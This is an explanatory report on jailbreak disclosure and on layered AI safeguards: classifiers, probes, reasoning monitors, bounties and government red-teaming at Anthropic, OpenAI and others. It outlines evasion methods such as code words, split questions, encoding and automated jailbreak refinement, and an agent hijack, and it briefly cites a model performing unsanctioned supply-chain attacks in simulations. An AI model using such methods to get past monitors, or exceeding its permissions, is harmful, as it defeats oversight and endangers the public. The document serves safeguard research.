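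Long secrecy is easier to justify for jailbreaks than for software. A patched program is usually safe from the old attack, whereas Shen and colleagues revived many blocked prompts by changing a few words. Publishing a "fixed" jailbreak could therefore give people most of a working one. OpenAI also reuses its challenge, so it presumably doesn't want the questions to circulate.

But this only justifies hiding the prompts, the questions and the dangerous answers. It doesn't justify hiding that somebody succeeded or how long the company took to respond, and it is a poor reason not to warn another developer with the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this division, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected companies. They also want developers to publish the standards they use to grade jailbreaks, because a company that grades its own failures has a reason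 to understate their severity.

Strict terms may also deter the people developers most want. After OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, one commenter on the forum Hacker News wrote that the work was in their field but that the agreement was a lot to ask. Someone who doesn't take part can still post a jailbreak on social media or sell it. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious person who finds a jailbreak may prefer the black market.

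Anthropic set up a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 after the US government intervened over that model in June 2026. The programme is unpaid, but anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent body to receive reports and pass them to every affected developer. The CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has played this role for software since 1988. In January 2025 it published a notice about a jailbreak that an outside researcher had found in ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, so a jailbreak can go through the ordinary process even though it involves no faulty line of code. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws straight to the centre, though developers don't have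 to respond to them.

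## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's bounty of August 2024 and its public challenge of February 2025 both tested Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's name for a pair of classifiers outside the model that check its input and output. Unlike OpenAI's moderation classifier, which covers broad categories, they cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic built them expecting people to attack them.

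Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* why they didn't rely on more refusal training. In early experiments, they trained a model to refuse the attacks that had worked on it, but the training didn't reliably carry over to other settings, such as code instead of ordinary text. Wei and colleagues had described this problem in 2023 as mismatched generalisation.

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, and gave DAN as an example. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many different questions, and couldn't check them. A jailbreak that worked on only one question would leave this person stuck at the next. They therefore called a jailbreak universal if it reliably worked on the vast majority of questions in one subject area, such as chemical weapons.

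### Written rules and invented examples

The system starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what the classifiers should block or allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas.

The list of permitted topics matters as much as the list of forbidden ones, because it teaches the classifiers what not to block. The chemical weapons version lists school chemistry, cooking, medicines and soap, along with crimes unrelated to chemical weapons, such as counterfeiting money. The classifiers should let requests about those crimes through, and the model's own refusal training has to handle them.

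Anthropic then needed thousands of harmful and harmless examples. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write them, whereas Markov and colleagues had searched real traffic for harmful texts. They used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to assist users without teaching it to refuse. The model wrote requests for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removed any refusals.

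To make the examples more varied, Anthropic had software translate them, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also gave a model descriptions of known techniques and asked it to devise new attacks, including long ones spread over several messages.

Anthropic added a pool of ordinary, harmless requests and replies, which it got from outside contractors rather than from its customers' conversations. Public jailbreaks could therefore influence the training data as techniques to describe or imitate, without Anthropic having to collect examples from users. Anthropic did later use a sample of real conversations to measure how often the finished classifiers refused.

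Synthetic data also makes the system quick to change. To block a new subject, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate new examples, whereas a team that depends on real examples must wait for misuse to occur.

### How the two classifiers work

Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned for the task. The input classifier examines everything the user has sent and estimates whether it is harmful. Anthropic also trained it to block requests for encoded replies, which the output classifier might not be able to decode.

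After every token the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. If the library's chatbot had such a classifier and began, "In the last chapter, the inspector reveals that the murderer is", the estimate would rise through the sentence, and the system might stop the reply before the name. Bing's filter in 2023 instead removed text that Kevin Roose had already read.

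This is harder to train than it sounds, because the training examples carry only one label each. A reply as a whole is harmful or harmless, but the classifier must give a score at every token. Write s₁, s₂, … for the scores after each token. One option is to compare every score with the label for the whole reply. Another is to use the highest score so far,

mₜ = max(s₁, …, sₜ).

This second option fits the real situation better, because once the system has stopped a reply it can't take the decision back. But only the token with the highest score then affects the training, which can make it unstable. Sharma and colleagues combined the two as

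pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · mₜ,

and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The classifier thus began with the easier task and finished with the realistic one.

A classifier of this kind could recognise a harmful reply but still stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues tested for this on 10,000 attacks. They cut off each reply at the point where the output classifier would have stopped it and had a language model judge what the user would have seen. The system had stopped the reply too late in 117 cases, about 1.2%.

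### The prototype bounty

Anthropic first tested a prototype through the invitation-only bounty. It chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. Over two months they tried to find one jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about weapons. Anthropic estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a plausible range from 3,242 to 7,417. The commonly quoted figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from this estimate, which could be too high because it relies partly on participants' own reports of their hours.

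For each question, Anthropic had the helpful-only model write several answers and made a checklist of the details in them. A reply counted as a success if it earned at least half as many points as the helpful-only model's average answer.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Participants sent in 113 reports, and none contained successful answers to all ten questions. Nine contained successful answers to more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had successful answers to more than five questions, and the most successful participant had six across all of their reports.

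Even these partial successes probably overstate the danger, because the participants with the best reports had found weaknesses in the marking scheme more than in the classifiers. They had often reworded a question until it was almost innocent, or had obtained very long replies that scored points because of their length.

One report appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the software around the output classifier. The system could still send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

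To compare the layers, Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the participants' prompts with different protections in place:

| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because many participants changed their questions so much that even an unguarded model gave them little of value. The small gap between the first two rows is more surprising, because it means that refusal training alone did very little against people who were trying hard.

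Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate what partial success would be worth to an attacker. In their simplified model, a weapon takes N steps, and the attacker must complete all of them. With full details each step succeeds 95% of the time, and with half the details 50% of the time. Based on the best participant, they assumed that someone facing the classifiers would get full details for 60% of steps and half the details for the rest. The chance of completing an average step is then

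0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Over 50 steps, an attacker with an unguarded model would succeed with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With the classifiers, the probability falls to 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million. This calculation assumes that attackers cannot retry a failed step, which real attackers presumably could, and Sharma and colleagues offer it only as an illustration. Still, it explains why they cared about the amount of detail in a reply, which a count of refusals does not measure.

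The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, which made it unsuitable for deployment. The bounty had shown that classifiers could resist jailbreaks for two months when Anthropic ignored the effect on ordinary users.

### The lighter version and the price of a refusal

Anthropic then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. The company based the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. It also greatly expanded the list of permitted topics and adjusted the thresholds.

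For the main test of the classifiers, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts by combining known techniques, newer ones from its own red-teaming, and changes to the text such as translation. No human attackers took part. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them.

Anthropic had removed prompts that failed even on an unguarded model, so the 86% doesn't describe jailbreaks in general. The test also used prompts fixed in advance, whereas a person can try something else after an attempt fails.

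The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of the computing needed to run the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which sounds negligible. But suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day. The rise then means

10,000,000 × 0.0038 = 38,000 more refusals a day,

nearly all of them false. Suppose further that 100 of the day's requests come from people who really want help with a chemical weapon, and that the classifiers catch 95 of them. The service would turn away about 400 harmless requests for every dangerous one it stopped. At the prototype's rate of 44%, it would refuse 4.4 million requests a day.

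Anthropic measured the 0.38-point increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the company acknowledged that the increase was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student would be refused more often than someone asking for help with a cover letter.

### The public demonstration

The public challenge of February 2025 had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The number of participants may have been higher, because Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the 339 as those who got past the classifiers on the first question.

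Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants, including a team of two, passed them in the last two days. Anthropic judged that the team had found a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's method was a borderline case because he had to supply parts of the last answer himself and rework the prompt for some other questions. The remaining two entrants got answers to every question, but Anthropic did not consider their methods universal. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

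(When Anthropic summarised this history in 2026, it wrote that a bug bounty had produced one universal jailbreak. That result came from the demonstration, and the prototype bounty produced none.)

Each winner needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after answering the first seven questions, the entrants who solved the eighth spent at least three more hours on it. By contrast, anyone could copy DAN from a forum and use it immediately.

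Anthropic also reported that successful jailbreaks usually produced less detailed replies than the unguarded model did. Across the eight questions, these replies scored on average about 70% as many points as the unguarded model's, though on one question they scored slightly higher. The comparison overstates how much detail the classifiers removed, because entrants moved on as soon as a reply passed and had no reason to improve it.

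The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader told entrants whether each answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal service it could watch for users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses those users found.

Differences between the two tests may help explain why the public found in a week what invited testers had missed in two months. The invited testers in the bounty attacked a prototype, a different system with different questions and a very high refusal rate that must have made it harder to jailbreak. They also got much less feedback than the public did.

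### ASL-3 and the layers around the classifiers

Anthropic put the classifiers into regular service on 22 May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, commits the company to matching a model's safeguards to its capabilities. The policy required Anthropic to protect a model under a set of measures called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) once the model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make or use a weapon of the kinds listed above.

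Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model was clearly better than its predecessor at some relevant tasks and that the company couldn't rule out the need for more protection. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, kept the older protections, which relied more on refusal training.

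The policy was explicitly connected to public jailbreaks. According to the safeguards report, universal jailbreaks were widely accessible when Anthropic made the commitment, and almost anyone could use them. The company worried most about a person finding a working jailbreak through an internet search and using it for weeks to get advice on a weapon. Public discovery supplied working attacks to people who couldn't have devised their own.

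The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the new measures did not aim to stop narrow jailbreaks or the extraction of single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. By the time of Claude Fable 5, in 2026, Anthropic also had classifiers for cyberattacks.

Anthropic supported the Constitutional Classifiers with several other safeguards. Slower, more accurate classifiers checked conversations afterwards for jailbreaks that had got through. Contractors watched forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and Anthropic offered a standing bounty to people who reported them. Organisations with a legitimate need could use the model without some of the blocking once Anthropic had vetted them.

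Anthropic also planned for jailbreaks that got past its classifiers. When it learned of one, it could have a language model write many variations on it and train a new classifier on them. It tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, divided by date. Training on variations of the older half cut the success rate of the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to produce and one or two hours to evaluate, though deploying it could take days. The training also raised false refusals on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

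This improves considerably on the patching of ChatGPT in 2023, because the training now includes the variations. The test does not show how well the method handles a completely new kind of attack, and Anthropic expected some attacks to require new defences that would take weeks or months.

Before the release, Anthropic also tested the new production classifiers on successful jailbreaks from early bounty testing. They blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood the bounty. This was encouraging because the new classifiers also refused far less ordinary traffic. But Anthropic cautioned that they were smaller than those in the public demonstration and might be less robust against human attackers.

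Anthropic expected that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. It considered this acceptable because it expected a weapons project to need help over weeks or months, which a jailbreak that works for a day or two would not provide.

The argument depends heavily on this assumption. A person might instead get a good plan in one long session and carry it out without further help. Anthropic thought this less likely, but wrote that it was "not in a position to have a confident view".

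### What government testers found

Anthropic had also given access to the classifiers to two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They tested several versions before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the results in general terms.

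The testers found several universal jailbreaks. Some of their attacks disguised or encoded the harmful content, some divided it into harmless-looking pieces, and some added text that misled the classifiers. They also built a program that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one.

Anthropic patched some of these flaws individually. It decided that a patch would not be enough for one universal jailbreak, so it restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack. Of the tests Anthropic has described, this is the clearest case of a single finding changing the design, and it came from invited outside testing.

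The government testers had great advantages over the public. Anthropic gave them versions of the model with none, some or all of its safeguards, so they could develop an attack in stages. They had internal documents about the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and they could see the classifiers' scores. During important periods they were in touch with Anthropic every day. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that their access included non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

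Their success shows that the bounty and the demonstration had missed some flaws, but we can't infer from it how easily an outsider could have found them. Anthropic believes that bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialists with deep access find the subtler problems. That is plausible, but the specialists also had far more information, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to their skill.

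### The 2026 redesign

In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which traced the first design's remaining weaknesses to a single cause. The input classifier judged the request, and the output classifier judged the reply without seeing the request, so an attacker could hide harm that showed only when the two were read together.

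Attackers could hide the meaning of a model's reply by asking it to use code words. For example, a user might ask a library's chatbot to refer to each suspect in a detective novel by the name of a fruit. The reply "It was the plum" is meaningless to a classifier that checks only the output, and the request looks like a slightly odd but innocent game to the input classifier. Attackers could also split a forbidden question into pieces and scatter them through a long, harmless text, so that the question became recognisable only when the model put it together.

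Such tricks make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on a test of advanced science questions, on which Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. It scored 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find other methods that reduced the model's accuracy less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the request as the reply is being written. It takes about 50% more compute than the earlier pair because a larger model now has to check the reply. To reduce the compute, they split the work into two stages. A lightweight classifier examined everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to a better one. The first stage could flag exchanges on weak evidence, since a false alarm led only to a second check that the user didn't notice.

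The final version replaced the cheap classifier with something cheaper still. As a language model writes, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token. Normally the system uses them once and discards them. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula that turns these numbers into a score for harm:

zₜ = W · aₜ + b.

Here aₜ stands for the activations at token t, and W and b are the probe's learned weights. The model has already done most of the computation by producing the activations. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

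During training, Anthropic averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not get a whole reply flagged. It also gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Without this weighting, training on replies that began harmlessly and then turned harmful would have led the probe to flag harmless openings.

If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to the second stage, where the system combines it with a separate exchange classifier's score:

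z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier).

Combining the probe with a separate classifier helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. The pair did much better on recorded jailbreaks than either alone. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Anthropic argues that attackers will find a model's activations harder to manipulate than its replies. That may be right, but the human testers attacked the complete system, so their results don't measure how hard the probe alone is to fool.

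Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a high-risk flaw whenever a single attack got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The last column multiplies each refusal rate by the imaginary chatbot's 10 million daily requests.

| Design | Computing cost, first design = 100 | High-risk flaws found | Refusal rate on real traffic | Refusals a day |
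|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 5,000 |

The reduction in compute is the most convincing result. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the early 2025 version.

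The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% was an uncertain estimate for a different set of classifiers, as described above. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design with newer training and measured it on real traffic, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that, and slightly higher than the rates of the two designs in between. It was measured during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025.

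Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours of work. They found no universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions, whereas testers had found four against the old design. They found 0.005 flaws per thousand attempts, the lowest rate among the four systems.

With so few flaws, luck could account for much of the difference. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up between three and four flaws on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, and partway through the comparison Anthropic replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards. The final system is probably harder to break than the first, but these numbers are not enough to establish that it is nearly four times as hard.

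Results for the two-stage design are a further reason for caution. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak against it in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The published record of 1,736 hours of testing on the final system doesn't include a comparable attack by such experts, so the absence of a universal jailbreak against it may partly reflect who tried to find one.

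## OpenAI's biology and cyber safeguards under outside testing, 2025 to 2026

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic put its classifiers into service, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could, as a precaution. OpenAI therefore added safeguards under its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

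OpenAI's safeguards broadly resembled Anthropic's, but OpenAI published more figures on what government testers found. A year later, two outside organisations tested a newer OpenAI model and got results that seem contradictory at first.

### The layers in order

OpenAI started with the model's training, for which it sorted risky biological content into levels. The weaponisation level covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual-use content is practical help with designing, altering or growing a self-replicating agent such as a virus, and a vaccine researcher might need the same help. General explanations that wouldn't let anyone run an experiment count as low-risk. OpenAI trained the model to refuse every request for weaponisation help and never to give detailed, practical help on dual-use topics.

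Two other models check each conversation in real time. A fast topic classifier identifies content related to biology, which the system passes to a reasoning monitor, a slower language model that reasons in writing before giving a result. The monitor assigns the reply to a category, which determines whether the user may see it. In the library example, the topic classifier would pick out conversations about detective novels but not questions about opening hours, and the monitor would check the selected conversations for the murderer's name.

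Most conversations therefore skip the expensive check, as they do in Anthropic's 2026 redesign.

The system covers all of ChatGPT agent's traffic, including users' messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final reply. However, OpenAI acknowledged that forbidden material could appear briefly in the running summary the agent shows users while it works, before the system blocked the final answer. Bing's filter had the same weakness in 2023. OpenAI thought the summaries were unlikely to contain enough detail to do harm.

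The remaining protections apply to users rather than individual messages. Automated systems and specialists in biological threats review conversations, and OpenAI bans users who try to get help with a weapon. It also looks for banned users who return under new accounts, and in extreme cases it may inform the police. OpenAI was also building a trusted access programme that would give vetted organisations in fields such as biodefence detailed answers to dual-use questions, while still blocking help with weaponisation.

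Bans matter because OpenAI, like Anthropic, assumes that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. Someone who gets one dangerous answer past the monitor can still be banned before getting another.

OpenAI also set up a team to fix jailbreaks found after release. The team collects them from social media, the biology bounty and real traffic, reproduces them, and then patches the monitors or retrains the model. Users who post jailbreaks publicly may therefore now be helping OpenAI fix them, even unintentionally.

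### How much each layer catches

OpenAI published results for three of the layers:

| Layer | Test material | Safe replies, or target content caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Prompts from specialists trying to break it | 87.9% | – |
| Trained model | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% | – |
| Topic classifier | Prompts and replies representing real traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
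| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The monitor only examines what the topic classifier passes on, so both have to work. If their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80

of dangerous replies. The trained model gave unsafe replies to 12.1% of the specialists' prompts. If the two monitoring stages then missed a fifth of those, the share of prompts that got a dangerous answer would be

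0.121 × 0.20 ≈ 0.024,

or about one in forty.

OpenAI gives no combined figure of this kind. The true figure could be lower, because the monitor was tested on unusually hard cases, or higher, because the layers may fail together. For instance, a disguise that gets a request past the model's training might also hide the reply's meaning from the monitor.

OpenAI chose to catch more dangerous content and accept more false alarms. The topic classifier's false alarms do little harm, since they lead only to a second check. The monitor's false alarms are more serious. About a third of what it flagged in the hard test was acceptable, so a biologist whose question resembled those cases could expect some false refusals.

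### What testers found in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

Before the release, OpenAI asked 16 experienced testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety to look for universal jailbreaks. They made 179 submissions, 25 of which were complaints that the model had refused something harmless. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's threshold for biological risk. OpenAI says that it either fixed each of these or decided on review that the content was allowed. It doesn't say how many it fixed, so we can't tell how many real flaws the testers found.

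FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave heads, tested ChatGPT agent for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some of the safeguard layers but not all. FAR.AI noted that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It still considered this better than checking only the final reply, since the reasoning can reveal how the model interprets the user's request. ChatGPT agent seemed to FAR.AI to be more resistant to biological jailbreaks than the other models it had tested in a comparable way.

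The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran four rounds of testing, at first on OpenAI's o3 with an earlier version of the safeguards, and OpenAI made fixes between rounds. The institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all of them.

The work continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports between May and August. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies. Another group of flaws came from how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. As with the software error in Anthropic's prototype, testing a classifier on its own would not have revealed these flaws, which is a good argument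 for letting outsiders attack the finished product.

By the end, according to OpenAI, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags while the institute was developing it. An ordinary user would probably have been banned before completing the attack, but this is an inference, because OpenAI had switched off bans for the institute's testers. A determined attacker might also spread the work over many accounts, a tactic mentioned in OpenAI's own threat analysis.

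In a separate test of enforcement, OpenAI sent two days of its testers' traffic through the normal review process. The process flagged every tester active in those two days, and staff banned them all. Testers who attack a model full-time are presumably easier to notice than someone who asks one careful question a week.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined two ordinary security flaws in ChatGPT agent with a way of hijacking the agent. This let it control the computer session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack, which is closer to prompt injection than to a jailbreak, worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but kept testing after the release, so some users may have had the vulnerable version.

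### Did it help novices?

Most jailbreak tests count the replies that a model should have refused. OpenAI also tried to measure whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards in place, would make an untrained person any more capable. It had people without a background in biology answer questions about producing anthrax or abrin, a plant poison. Each person took one 60-minute quiz using ordinary search engines and another using both search engines and ChatGPT agent.

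| Subject | Average score without ChatGPT agent | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect and didn't find one, so a smaller benefit remains possible, especially for abrin. The one-hour limit is a bigger weakness, because the attack that worries OpenAI would take weeks or months. Still, the result somewhat supports OpenAI's view that a novice could not easily collect harmful information from the product bit by bit.

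### Forty times the effort

In December 2025, UK AISI published results from two years of testing more than 30 models from various developers. It reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025) and said it had found universal jailbreaks in all of them (*5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*).

In some cases, universal jailbreaks took much longer to find than before. The institute tested two leading systems released six months apart, and an expert took about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. The attacks found on the two systems worked about equally well.

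This is some of the best evidence that layered safeguards have some effect, because it measures the time needed to get past them, which they are meant to increase. But it compares only two systems, which the institute doesn't name. The ratio also gives little indication of the absolute level of protection, since a fortyfold increase would turn ten minutes into less than seven hours but a working week into most of a year. UK AISI cautions that it measured whether the models complied with requests, not whether their answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

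The institute chose biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, for the comparison. It found that protection varied greatly with the developer, the type of request and whether the model had open weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor them or ban them, so the developer has to rely mainly on training.

### Why biology is better protected than hacking

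Protection varies by topic partly because developers choose which topics to monitor. ChatGPT agent's topic classifier screened only for biology, so a request for help with fraud would have been subject to the model's training and OpenAI's general enforcement of its rules, but not to the reasoning monitor.

A monitor also works better where harmful requests look different from harmless ones. Few people need practical help with growing a dangerous virus, and OpenAI can vet many of those who do. In computer security, attackers and defenders often ask the same question. A programmer who asks for the weak point in some code may want to fix it or exploit it, and the correct answer is the same either way.

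According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, the company allows everyone to use the models for debugging, education and human-directed searches for vulnerabilities. It forbids spreading advanced malware, and it blocks long automated searches for flaws combined with attacks on other people's live systems, unless the user has special permission. Whether a use is allowed can depend on who owns the system being examined, which the conversation may not reveal.

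GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI kept the topic classifiers and the reasoning monitor for all three and extended them to cybersecurity. For Sol and the mid-range model, it added classifiers that use the model's internal activations, much as Anthropic's probes do. If these classifiers detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether to block it.

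OpenAI tested how much dangerous content the classifiers and monitor caught together, using examples that specialists had checked:

| What the system examined | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Replies | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher than the others, presumably because the system gets a second chance: it can catch a reply after missing the prompt. This second chance was worth a good deal in biology and almost nothing in cybersecurity. If the two checks had missed different cases at random, the overall figure for cybersecurity would have been

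1 − (1 − 0.749) × (1 − 0.798) ≈ 0.95.

It was 81%, so the checks mostly missed the same cases. One plausible reason is that a request that looks like legitimate defensive work tends to get a reply that looks like it too. (OpenAI built the two sets of examples separately, so some of the gap between biology and cybersecurity may come from the difficulty of the examples.)

Sol's own training, however, made it slightly more permissive in biology than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It gave safe replies to 94.3% of the most severe biological prompts, down from 95.8%, and answered 98.9% of harmless biology questions, up from 91.7%. OpenAI could accept this change because the monitors provided additional protection.

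In cybersecurity, OpenAI accepted more false refusals. It says that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and can get in the way of legitimate users. These users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model, or verify their identity and apply to a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Instead of banning a suspicious account, OpenAI can also monitor it more closely, apply stricter blocking or suggest that the user apply for trusted access.

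### The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI first ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours. It then measured how many tasks from CyberGym, a set of computer security problems, an attacker could complete with the best jailbreak it had found. With blocking switched off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. Worryingly, the jailbreak barely reduced Sol's ability, whereas the tricks that Anthropic tested made Claude much worse at science questions.

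With the safeguards on, the attacker completed 10% of the tasks, and after further fixes none. The zero applies only to this particular attack.

Four private organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI let them read the reasoning monitor's working and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. It says it dealt with all their findings before the launch.

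UK AISI had similar access but got less reassuring results. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, apparently without reducing its abilities. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The Decoder had previously reported that the institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

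This finding is credible even though it comes from the developer, because OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate it. It suggests that the large gains in biology had not carried over to cybersecurity by July 2026. OpenAI replies that a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, so it would have many chances to interrupt one through monitoring and bans. A jailbreak that keeps working through long tasks weakens this argument, though an attacker would still have to avoid being banned.

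UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reports a later test in which the testers switched off the model's cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt without them. The results therefore can't show whether OpenAI's safeguards had improved since GPT-5.6.

### The same attacks on four developers' models

Government testers usually work with one AI company at a time, under conditions that vary. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks on models from four companies, using only the access that any software developer can buy. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the design.

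The researchers collected 67 techniques that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Most were adapted from published research, code repositories and online communities. Software assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. The researchers also prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 each on chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

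To save money, the researchers first tried every combination on eight requests per subject. Those that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of the 72 requests in any one subject. A language model graded the replies for compliance, relevance and how much harmful detail from a checklist they contained.

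| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

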